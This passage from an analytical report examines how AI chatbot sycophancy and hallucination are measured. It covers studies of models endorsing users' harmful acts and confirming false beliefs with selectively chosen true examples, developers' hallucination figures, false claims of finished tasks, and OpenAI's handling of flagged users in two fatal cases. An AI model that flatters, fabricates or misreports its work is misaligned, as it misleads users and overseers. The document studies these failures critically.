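The simplest way to measure sycophancy is to script a user who makes a false claim, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and record whether the chatbot agrees. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, summarise two such studies. Wang and colleagues added a statement of a wrong belief, such as "I believe the answer is X", to questions, and models from seven families agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. Fanous and colleagues had users dispute models' answers to medical and mathematical questions, and found sycophancy in 58.2% of cases. That figure includes cases in which the model changed a wrong answer to a right one after the user objected, which many people would consider an improvement. The models changed a right answer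 to a wrong one in only 14.7% of cases.

Scripted tests work best where there is a known right answer. Nobody can look up whether a user should leave their husband.

The system card for GPT-5, from August 2025, contained the first figures to follow OpenAI's promise. On a fixed set of messages resembling real traffic, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy, GPT-5's main model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040 (lower is better). OpenAI also sampled real replies during early A/B tests and found sycophancy 69% less prevalent with the new main model among free users and 75% less among paying users. As with its figures on mental distress, OpenAI published the reduction but not the starting rate.

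OpenAI's August 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 Sol has sections on hallucination, mental health and attempts to bypass safeguards, but none on sycophancy. The closest measure is a test of emotional reliance, on which Sol scored 0.961, against 0.989 for its predecessor. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra had improved on Sol in the same kind of test. These scores are a poor substitute for a measure of sycophancy, because a model can encourage someone to see their friends more often and still praise their bad business plan.

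Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5, from June 2026, describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" compared with the previous Sonnet model. The company's study of guidance conversations found an overall sycophancy rate of 9%. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Claude Cuts Sycophancy 50% in New Relationship Guidance Models* reports that the rate was 18% when users pushed back, twice the rate when they didn't, and that the problem was particularly pronounced in discussions of relationships. Anthropic attributes this to Claude getting only one side of the story and being trained to be empathetic, which make it harder to stay neutral under pressure. The company then created artificial training conversations about relationships, and reported that the next model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic half as often.

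If more people began asking Claude about their relationships, its overall rate would probably rise even if the model stayed the same.

### Comparing chatbots with people

Where there is no right answer, researchers can compare a chatbot's replies with what people would say. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) did this for 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini. Its 11,587 prompts came from three sources: general requests for advice, posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and statements about harmful actions such as forging a supervisor's signature. A language model, checked against human raters, judged whether each reply endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

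The main result is that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This is an overall figure, not one for harmful or deceptive behaviour alone. For statements about harmful actions, the study reports an average endorsement rate of 47%, with no human rate for comparison. For general advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time and the models' rate was "48% higher". That could mean a relative increase of 48%, to about 58%, or an increase of 48 percentage points, to 87%.

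The rates for advice and harmful actions exclude replies that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the action. Of the 6,560 harmful statements, the median model gave a clear verdict on 1,432. If such a model endorsed 47% of those, it endorsed about a tenth of all the harmful statements it received. That is still many endorsements of acts such as forgery or deceit, but a much smaller share than "nearly half".

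The models sided with the user in 51% of the Reddit posts. The human rate was zero because Cheng and colleagues had chosen only posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The result shows that models often excuse people whom a crowd would blame, but not how much models and people would differ on an ordinary sample of quarrels, where the user is sometimes right.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments on 2,405 English-speaking Americans, average age 38, to test how such replies affect people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers set the sycophantic chatbot to endorse users about as often as leading commercial models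 do. The table compares people who received sycophantic replies with those who received critical ones.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, reply in a warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dilemma, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

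The effects were smallest in the most realistic experiment, where a single short conversation reduced willingness to repair the conflict by about half a point on a seven-point scale. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones.

People also rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model's competence 6% to 8% more and its integrity 6% to 9% more, and were 13% more inclined to return to it. Some described it as objective or fair. These results help to explain the GPT-4o episode, because a company that compares two models by asking users which they prefer should expect the more sycophantic one to do well.

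The main weakness of the experiments is that they had no neutral condition. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval. Without a neutral condition, the differences in the table could come from flattery making people stubborn, criticism making them contrite, or both. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a response in *Science*, says the study shows a causal link between how developers align models and how people then behave. That slightly overstates the evidence. Apart from the letters, the experiments measured only intentions, minutes after the conversation, so it is unknown whether anyone went on to lose a friend.

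### Misleading people with true statements

Batista and Griffiths argue that a sycophantic chatbot can mislead people without telling them anything false. In their account, the chatbot picks examples that fit what the user already believes, and the user mistakes them for a representative sample.

Suppose you are guessing a rule for sequences of three numbers, and the first example is 2-4-6. The true rule is "all even", which 100 sequences satisfy, but you think there is an 80% chance that it is "even numbers going up by two", which only five of them satisfy. You tell the chatbot your guess and it offers 8-10-12. That sequence had a one-in-five chance of appearing under your rule and a one-in-a-hundred chance under the true one. By Bayes' rule, your confidence in the wrong rule should rise from 80% to almost 99%. A sequence drawn at random from the hundred would have disproved your guess 95%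 of the time.

The paper proves a general version of this. Let *d*₀ be the first evidence a person sees, *h* a hypothesis, and *d*₁ an example that the chatbot generates to fit whichever hypothesis the person states. If people state each hypothesis as often as its probability warrants, then

E[p(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁)] = p(*h* | *d*₀).

On average, then, the conversation leaves people's beliefs unchanged. Those who guessed wrongly become surer of their guess, and those who guessed rightly tend to as well, so the group learns nothing. This happens even to people who are neither vain nor closed-minded, if they wrongly assume that the chatbot chose its examples without regard to their guess.

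Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 people, using the even-numbers rule and OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Over three rounds, participants saw a sequence, stated their guess and rated their confidence in it.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even-number sequences | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
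| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction (default GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used the default model did no better than those whose chatbot was told to confirm their guesses. People given random sequences were five times as likely to find the rule as those who used the default model. In a fifth group, the chatbot was told to praise participants enthusiastically but not how to pick sequences. In that group, 11.8% found the rule, so praise alone doesn't seem to have been the problem.

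Batista and Griffiths suggest that the default model may have taken a stated guess as a request for examples that fit it, which would be a misunderstanding more than flattery. The task was also abstract, with nothing at stake, and the typical participant spent about five minutes on it. But the experiment exposes a gap in the usual tests. Every sequence in the confirming condition obeyed the true rule, so a grader looking for false statements would have found none, and one looking for praise might have found none either. To detect this kind of sycophancy, a developer would have to ask the same question on behalf of users with opposite beliefs and check whether they receive different evidence.

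### Why scores from two developers cannot be compared

Researchers do not agree on what counts as sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists four definitions in use: agreeing with factual errors, endorsing users' actions in personal conflicts, supporting their political views, and failing to question how they frame a request for advice. A model could do well on one and badly on another, for example by correcting users' factual errors but always taking their side in family disputes.

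Even with a shared definition, developers' scores would be comparable only if they used the same prompts, grader and denominator. Anthropic's 9% is a share of guidance conversations, while OpenAI's 0.052 is a score on messages chosen because they might provoke a bad reply, so these figures don't show which company's model is better. OpenAI warns in its August 2026 card that scores from its earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones, because its policies, graders and test questions change. Outsiders could avoid this problem by running one test on every company's model, as Cheng and colleagues did, though only for prompts they write or collect themselves. Public logs of sycophantic outputs, which a group of attorneys general has demanded, would add examples from real use.

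### Warmth and sycophancy

Developers also disagree with some of their users about how agreeable a chatbot should be. Anthropic's *Protecting the Wellbeing of Our Users* (2025) defines sycophancy in contrast to what is "truthful and beneficial". This definition allows kindness, but someone still has to decide what is beneficial. A person whose mother has just died may want comfort rather than an accurate account of the mistakes they made in caring for her. Batista and Griffiths also note that following the user's lead is often right in creative work.

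Cheng and colleagues varied both the tone and the content of chatbot replies. They found that people's judgements of who was right depended on whether the reply endorsed their behaviour, and that a warm tone made no difference. On this evidence, a developer can make a chatbot friendly without making it sycophantic, and can't cure sycophancy by making it colder.

Agreement with what a user says is harder to separate from emotional support, because it isn't always pleasant. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) distinguishes sycophancy about facts, reasoning and emotions. Its example for reasoning is a student who has failed an exam and believes their future is ruined. The reply "You're probably right" would be sycophantic but discouraging. A reply that takes the student's disappointment seriously but disputes the conclusion would be kinder and more accurate.

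In its first post on the GPT-4o update, OpenAI proposed giving users more control, since one default personality can't suit 500 million people. This works well for matters of taste, such as how many jokes a chatbot makes, but less well for sycophancy, because people who prefer flattering replies and believe them to be objective may well choose the setting that misleads them.

A developer can also overcorrect for sycophancy. Anthropic qualified its claim about Sonnet 5 by mentioning "wet blanket" responses, which err in the opposite direction. A chatbot that disagreed with everyone would get a perfect score on a test where the user is always wrong. To rule this out, developers would also have to publish how often the model disagrees with users who are right.

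## Hallucination rates in developers' system cards

Developers publish most hallucination rates in system cards, the reports on test results and known risks that come with new models. They don't use a common method. To interpret a rate, a reader needs to know what the tester counted as an error and how often the model attempted an answer, because a chatbot that said "I don't know" to every question would have a hallucination rate of zero.

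Some tests use short factual questions with one right answer, such as the year a bridge opened, usually without web search. Others split long answers into separate claims and check each one. Developers also sample production traffic, or write prompts that resemble it, and have another model check the replies for errors.

What counts as a hallucination can depend on what a test checks the answers against. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper, treats any statement in the documents a model learns from as a fact. By this definition, a model trained only on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it makes a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one, but not when it repeats one of Wikipedia's mistakes. Developers' graders use less extreme standards, but a grader that searches the web may also accept a falsehood if enough websites repeat it.

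### Right, wrong and declined

Suppose two models take the same 100-question test. Model A gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Model B gets 50 right and 10 wrong, and declines to answer the other 40.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, out of all questions | 60% | 50% |
| Wrong answers, out of all questions | 40% | 10% |
| Wrong answers, out of questions attempted | 40% | 16.7% |
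| Wrong answers, out of questions not answered correctly | 100% | 20% |

A is more accurate, but B hallucinates less by all three error rates. B's developer could truthfully publish a hallucination rate of 10%, 16.7% or 20%, and could say A's was 2.4, four or five times as high.

If both models know the same 50 answers and make the same 10 mistakes, they differ only on the 40 questions that B declined and A guessed at, getting 10 right and 30 wrong. Ten more correct answers are worth 30 more errors in a pub quiz but not in questions about drug doses, so no single rate is enough for every reader to choose between the models.

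*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026, reports that on a test of factual knowledge across languages, the model was wrong 12.1% of the time and answered "unsure" 55.2% of the time. The summary describes the model as "well-calibrated rather than overconfident". But if the remaining 32.7% of answers were right, the model was wrong on 27% of the questions it attempted.

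Later Claude models moved in the other direction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, includes results on factual questions that the model had to answer from memory. Mythos 5.1 declined less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score, which weighs wrong answers against right ones, was slightly lower, but within the margin of error. The result could therefore be reported as progress on accuracy or a setback on hallucination. Anthropic's summary mentions all three changes.

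### Claims and whole answers

Hallucination rates for longer answers can be calculated per claim or per answer. The website Aigazine reports both for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. OpenAI tested the model on thousands of prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations and used a grading model with web access to look for errors. *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a blog post about the release, repeats another set of rates that Mashable published from OpenAI's documentation.

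| Model | False claims | Answers with a major error | Rate reported by Mashable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% | 16.8% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% | 12.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% | 10.9% |

Mashable's higher rates probably come from tests without web search, since browsing lowers GPT-5.2's rate, according to the blog post. GPT-5.1 does better than GPT-5 in Mashable's figures but worse in the other two columns.

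Aigazine describes the improvement as roughly 30% to 40%. The same table gives six possible reductions, depending on the column and the older model used for comparison. They range from 14% (GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 in Mashable's figures) to 47% (the same two models, measured by false claims).

Even when few of a model's claims are false, many of its answers can contain an error. If 0.8% of claims are false and errors are independent, an answer with ten claims has a 7.7% chance of containing at least one false claim, and a report with fifty claims has a 33% chance. A model can also lower its error rate per claim by padding its answers. If one of an answer's ten claims is false, adding ten obvious truths reduces the error rate from 10% to 5%, but the reader is just as misinformed.

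At such low rates, the grader's mistakes also matter, as false alarms do in estimates of mental distress. A grader that wrongly rejected one true claim in 200 would add half a percentage point to the measured rate, more than half of the 0.8% that OpenAI reported. Kalai and colleagues note that a language model grading answers may also occasionally make the opposite mistake and accept a confident bluff as correct.

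### GPT-6 Astra and the rate that changed twice

OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra uses a much harder sample. It consists of de-identified ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. OpenAI measures how often Astra's reply contains any error and how often it repeats the flagged error. The second measure does not count new errors, so a model could score perfectly on it and still make an error in every reply.

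OpenAI reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at the fastest settings with little reasoning. It presents the results in a chart and gives no percentages in the text. It also warns readers to expect much higher error rates in this test than in production, because the test consists of cases prone to hallucination. As with OpenAI's mental health tests, a sample built from older models' failures also tends to overstate the newer model's improvement. The sample may also leave out some of the errors most likely to do harm, because users can flag only the errors they notice. For example, someone who believes an invented side effect of their medicine won't report it.

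The launch post did include a percentage. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) traced it through archived copies of the page.

| Version of the launch post | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September, early afternoon | 4.2% | 12.2% |
| 3 September, 5.20 p.m. | 2% | 9.4% |
| 4 September, evening | 4.2% | 12.2% |

Sol's rate was first 2.9 times Astra's, then 4.7 times, then 2.9 times again. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points", depending on the exact model version, the tools around it and the particular run. It also said it had made fixes so that the numbers represented its best estimate. This explanation is reasonable for a score of 60% on a coding test, but noise of a few points is about as large as a hallucination rate of 4.2%.

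Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers whom Forlini interviewed, complained that the system card gives barely any details of the hallucination test and omits the number of questions, which readers need to calculate the margin of error. If there were 500 questions, a rate of 4.2% would be 21 wrong answers and 2% would be 10, and the margin of error for the 4.2% would be about plus or minus 1.8 points. With 5,000 questions, it would be about 0.6 points.

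OpenAI handles corrections to the system card better. It keeps a dated change log there, where it disclosed on 22 September that it had misconfigured a health test and revised Astra's scores. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes didn't surprise him, but that he would like companies to say what changed in the test whenever they revise a score. OpenAI could do this for launch posts by adding a change log, which would take almost no work.

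### What the Claude cards separate

Anthropic doesn't publish a single hallucination rate for Claude. For its Mythos Preview system card, it separately tested factual questions in English and in several languages, questions with false premises, pressure to state something the model believes to be false, and "input" hallucinations. A false premise is a mistake built into the question, such as asking why a king who never married divorced his second wife. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Mythos Preview rejected such premises 80% of the time, compared with 76% for Claude Opus 4.6, but Anthropic had made the test harder, so neither figure is comparable with those in earlier cards.

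An input hallucination misrepresents something in the model's context, such as a file, a search result or an earlier message from the user. Tests of factual recall can't detect this, because a model that knows every capital city might still invent a clause when it summarises a tenancy agreement.

Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 for such errors in about 2,100 scenarios, in which AI models played the user and supplied files and tools, and a judge model scored Claude's behaviour. It found significantly fewer input hallucinations than in previous models, and fewer false claims to have finished a task. The scores depend on which scenarios Anthropic chose, and the company says they are mainly useful for comparing models. They don't measure how often Claude misreads a document in ordinary use. The judge was an older Claude model, which may overlook some of the same errors as the newer one.

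Some misleading answers contain no false statements, so these tests do not catch them. In its November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reports that the model cited literature with only shallow relevance and overestimated how novel small variations on existing work were (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). A model can cite a real paper and describe it correctly even when the paper does not support the point at issue.

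Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself, and outsiders who try to repeat such tests face practical obstacles. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate the earlier Claude Fable 5 because the system refused some of their prompts or passed them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The filters that trigger this look for questions on cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI engineering. Testers have to decide whether a refusal by the filter counts as "I don't know", and any error in a rerouted answer comes from Opus 4.8 rather than Fable 5. Some evaluators also withheld their private test questions because Anthropic required users to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days, which was a sensible precaution because a developer that has seen the questions could train on them.

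### Giving credit for "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues blame hallucination partly on tests that reward guessing. They checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but under its marking guide, that answer might still score below a passable one containing a hallucination.

This explains hallucination only if developers care enough about such scores to shape their models around them. Some evidence suggests that they do. Forlini found that OpenAI had replaced a coding score of 57.7% in the Astra launch post with 57.9%. This suggests that a company would be reluctant to give up several points for a model that admits ignorance, though it doesn't show that OpenAI trained the model to guess.

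Kalai and colleagues don't think that more hallucination tests would solve the problem, because a few of them would be outweighed by all the tests that reward guessing. They propose changing the scoring of the main benchmarks and telling the model about it. Each question would come with a confidence target, *t*. A right answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn nothing, and a wrong answer would cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with probability *p* of being right would then expect to score

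*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

if it answered, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points. A model that is 95% sure expects to gain half a point by answering, and one that is 85% sure expects to lose half a point and should decline.

The two invented models show how much the penalty matters.

| Confidence target | Cost of a wrong answer | Model A's score | Model B's score |
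|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (ordinary scoring) | 0 | 60 | 50 |
| 50% | 1 | 20 | 40 |
| 90% | 9 | −300 | −40 |

Model A scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than a third of a point. At a target of 90%, both models would have scored higher by declining every question, but under the proposal the penalty would be stated in advance, so they could adjust. Some exams have long worked this way. Kalai and colleagues mention India's engineering entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT, in which candidates were told they would lose marks for wrong answers.

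It follows that developers should at least publish the numbers of right, wrong and declined answers together, because readers can calculate every rate from them. Developers could also publish results at several confidence targets. A model that judges its own certainty well should decline more as the target rises, and at a target of 90% no more than about a tenth of its attempted answers should be wrong. An outside body could check this without access to the developer's logs. Three of the four researchers who wrote the paper worked at OpenAI, but neither of the two hallucination measures in the Astra card includes how often the model declined or expressed doubt.

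The proposal works best for questions with short answers. Kalai and colleagues concede that dividing answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" is crude. "I think it was 1931, but check" fits none of these categories, and a biography with one wrong date is not as bad as one that invents a criminal record, though both would count as wrong. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because under ordinary scoring a model still gains by guessing when its search finds nothing.

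### Checks by journalists and judges

In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries examined about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news, in 14 languages. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common fault, with serious problems in 31% of answers, while 20% had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers.

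The 20% is the closest of these figures to a hallucination rate. It is more than three times the 5.8% of answers with a major error that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.2 two months later. The gap doesn't show that OpenAI understated the problem, because news changes quickly and is hard for a model that learned from older text, the broadcasters tested several companies' products, and journalists may be stricter than an automated grader. Broadcasters also compete with chatbots for their audience, so their interest in the result is the opposite of OpenAI's. The study's main advantage is that one group of people applied the same criteria to four rival products, which no system card does.

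False legal citations are easier to verify, because anyone can look up whether a case exists. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues) cites 2024 research that found specialised legal research tools hallucinated at high rates, even though their makers had advertised them as "hallucination-free". In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge had already fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had invented.

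Damien Charlotin, a legal scholar, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material in filings. By the end of 2025 it held several hundred decisions from many countries. Each entry rests on a court's finding or strong indication, so the cases are unusually well documented. But the database contains only the inventions that an opponent or judge caught and a court then wrote about, and nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with a chatbot in the same period. A growing count could mean that models are inventing more cases, that more lawyers are using them, or that judges have begun to check.

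A system card reports a hallucination rate for a set of test questions but doesn't track the consequences of false answers in real use. Charlotin's database records those consequences, but it can't provide a rate because it has no denominator.

### When a false statement is an incident

Nearly every false answer is harmless because the user notices the error, doesn't care, or never acts on it. In July 2025, people sent ChatGPT about 18 billion messages a week. If 1% of the replies contained a false statement, there would be 180 million false replies a week, more than anyone could report or read. If one in a million of those did serious harm, there would be 180 serious cases a week, a manageable number. Both rates are invented, but requiring a report of every hallucination would clearly make the serious cases hard to find.

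Gailmard and colleagues recommend requiring reports only for severe, narrowly defined events, at least at first, and leaving lesser harms to voluntary reporting. They warn that broad or vague duties can discourage participation or flood the system with poor data. For hallucinations, this means the duty to report would depend on consequences, such as death, serious injury or a large financial loss, rather than on how wrong the statement was.

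In 2023, Fred Riehl, the editor of a website about guns, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. ChatGPT replied that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from a gun-rights organisation. Walters had no part in the lawsuit, and ChatGPT had invented the accusation. Riehl checked it, recognised that it was false and did not publish it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and in May 2025 a court in Georgia ruled for the company, in part because Riehl had not believed the statement and Walters had not shown any damage.

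If only serious harm had to be reported, OpenAI would have had nothing to report. The OECD's definition would probably exclude the case too, while the AI Incident Database could include it as a near harm. It would be hard to call the answer itself minor, since a false accusation of embezzlement can end a career. It did not do so here because one reader was careful. ChatGPT also gave the lawyers in *Mata* confident fabrications, which they did not check properly and submitted to a court.

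A reporting threshold based on consequences also depends on someone telling the developer what happened. Riehl's conversation with ChatGPT contained the false accusation, but the logs would have been the same if he had published it. A duty to report could therefore begin only when the developer learns of the harm through a complaint, a lawsuit or the press. This gives companies a reason not to ask about harm, unless the rule also requires them to offer a complaints channel and read the complaints.

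A rule could instead apply to certain types of statement, whether or not anyone has been injured. Developers could use a classifier to find replies that accuse a named person of a crime or give a dose above the safe maximum. This would catch the answer about Walters, but it would also flag many accurate replies about convicted criminals, and somebody would have to check each accusation against the facts. Such a system seems better suited to producing a metric, such as the number of false accusations in a random sample of a million replies, than individual incident reports.

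A threshold based only on severity per person can miss errors that are small but widespread. If a chatbot gives the wrong deadline for claiming a $60 tax refund and 200,000 people miss it, they lose $12 million in total, though no one suffers a serious loss. The threshold would need to include the number of people who received the same false statement as well as the worst outcome for any one of them. Only the developer can count those people, by searching its logs for the wrong date once someone has pointed it out.

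## Two cases in which OpenAI's systems had flagged the user

When a classifier flags a dangerous conversation, the developer has to decide whether to tell anyone about the user. OpenAI's systems flagged messages from an American teenager who later died by suicide and from a Canadian user who later committed a mass shooting. Much of what the public knows about both cases comes from lawsuits, so many of the details are allegations.

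### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student from California, died on 11 April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in August 2025, and California has since named a chatbot law after him.

According to the complaint, as reported by PPC Land, OpenAI's moderation system checked Adam's conversations in real time for seven months and flagged 377 messages for self-harm content. It scored 181 of them above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%. The family's *First Amended Complaint* describes a decline that OpenAI's systems "tracked but never stopped". The family alleges that no safeguard ended the conversations or directed him to human help after these flags.

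If the scores were accurate, at least nine in ten messages scored above 90% were about self-harm, as were at least half of those scored between 50% and 90%, so at least about 100 of the flags were correct. Random errors would be very unlikely to produce that many flags on one account, but a systematic error could. For example, the same classifier might flag a novelist hundreds of times for writing about a suicidal character. Someone who read the conversations could more easily tell whether the flags came from such an error, but the figures don't show whether anyone at OpenAI read them.

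OpenAI answered the lawsuit in November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. OpenAI said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it.

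The family's account of the flags and OpenAI's account of the referrals could both be true, because a chatbot can urge someone to get help while nobody at the company steps in. Even if each referral answered a different flagged message, 100 referrals would cover only about a quarter of those messages. A referral also reaches only the user, who may ignore it. A public count of crisis referrals would have included more than 100 from this case without showing that the user had died.

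The complaint also alleges, as quoted by Tech Policy Press, that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. That total may include replies that named a suicide hotline, so one would have to read the replies to know how many did harm.

The parents also allege that OpenAI had removed a safeguard that automatically ended conversations when its monitoring detected suicidal thoughts or planning. Ostrovsky (2025) reported in October that the amended complaint accused OpenAI of relaxing its self-harm safeguards in the months before Adam's death. *News Alert* (2025), a notice publicising the amended complaint, says OpenAI relaxed them twice, both times to increase engagement, and that the family now alleges intentional misconduct instead of reckless indifference. If the allegations are true, the detection system worked, but OpenAI had removed the automatic response to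 what it detected. The allegations remain unproven, and the filing history in the March 2026 version of the encyclopedia article *Raine v. OpenAI* includes no verdict.

### Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at a school, and then herself. About two dozen other people were injured. According to one of the lawsuits that followed, OpenAI's systems had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025 for "gun violence activity and planning" (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*).

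In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy wrote that an automated system had detected the attacker's account and that human reviewers had then considered whether to ban it and whether to tell the police (O'Leary, 2026). They banned it but did not contact the police because they had not identified "credible and imminent planning", which was OpenAI's threshold for doing so. After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for spotting returning offenders had missed, and gave that account to the police.

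Accounts differ on how OpenAI reached its decision. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, published by a law firm that represents victims, relays a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees reviewed the account and some wanted to call the police, but company leaders decided against it. Thirty new lawsuits in September 2026 alleged that the public-relations team had overruled the safety team. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that the head of the public-relations team was involved, and denied that political or public-relations factors played a part. In a statement quoted by MobileSyrup (2026), he said human reviewers make the hardest decisions within standards meant to limit their discretion.

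### How the threshold changed

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible, because a user may pose a risk of imminent violence without discussing the target, means and timing with ChatGPT. Mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases. Under the new criteria, she said, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025.

She dated the work with outside experts to "several months ago", which could mean that the looser criteria were already in force before the attack. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that OpenAI did not answer when asked for the date. The date matters because OpenAI could have applied new criteria to accounts it had already banned, but O'Leary did not say whether it had.

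The published wording explains little about the change. Before the attack, the policy required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". In April 2026, after the revision, OpenAI still said that it notifies the police of "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The change was mostly in how reviewers interpret those words, and an outsider could judge that only from examples of cases that did and did not meet the standard.

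### What Canadian authorities have done

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa within weeks of the shooting. In a letter two days after the meeting, O'Leary made voluntary commitments that OpenAI would give Canadian police a direct contact, improve its detection of returning offenders, periodically review its automated thresholds and be more transparent about police referrals. In April, Altman apologised to the people of Tumbler Ridge. According to the Canadian lawyer Lee, he said he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI had not told the police about the banned account.

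The federal government introduced a bill in June. The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* explains that it would create a Digital Safety Commission, which could audit services and penalise them, and would require social media and chatbot companies to publish safety plans. The text published by the Parliament of Canada has these main provisions on users who may be dangerous to themselves or others:

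| Subject | What the bill would require of a chatbot's operator |
|---|---|
| A user who expresses suicidal thoughts, or an intention to self-harm or to kill or seriously injure someone | Interrupt the conversation at once and direct the user to a suitable crisis service where a human being is available |
| Criteria for telling the police about a risk to others | Disclose them, "if any" |
| Police notifications already made | Give the Commission their number, the agencies notified and the circumstances |
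| The public version of the plan | Leave out the circumstances, and anything else about a notification that could prejudice an investigation |

None of these provisions requires an operator to call the police or to have criteria for doing so, although later regulations could add emergency measures. The duty to interrupt the conversation might have applied in Adam Raine's case. It would have applied in the Tumbler Ridge attacker's case only if she had expressed an intention to kill or injure someone, and ChatGPT would then have directed her to a crisis service without warning anyone else.

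The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026) reports that British Columbia's attorney general considered the bill urgent but inadequate. In September, the province sued OpenAI in California, asserting that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy", according to Owen's *B.C. sues OpenAI* (2026). (The RCMP is Canada's federal police force.) Later that month, the attorney general asked the federal government to amend the criminal law to make AI companies accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

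British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents related to the shooting. OpenAI has challenged the order in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

The federal bill is still before a parliamentary committee. Law professor Geist's *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026) criticises it for leaving dozens of important issues to future regulations. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that the minister responsible cited Tumbler Ridge when he defended the bill before the committee in late November or early December.

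### Warnings, incident reports and statistics

People who say that OpenAI should have "reported" these users, or that AI companies should "report" more, can mean quite different things.

| | Warning about a person | Incident report to a regulator | Public statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Before harm | After harm | At regular intervals |
| Recipient | Police, a crisis service or family | A regulator | Everyone |
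| Identifies the user | Yes | Only if the regulator needs it | No |
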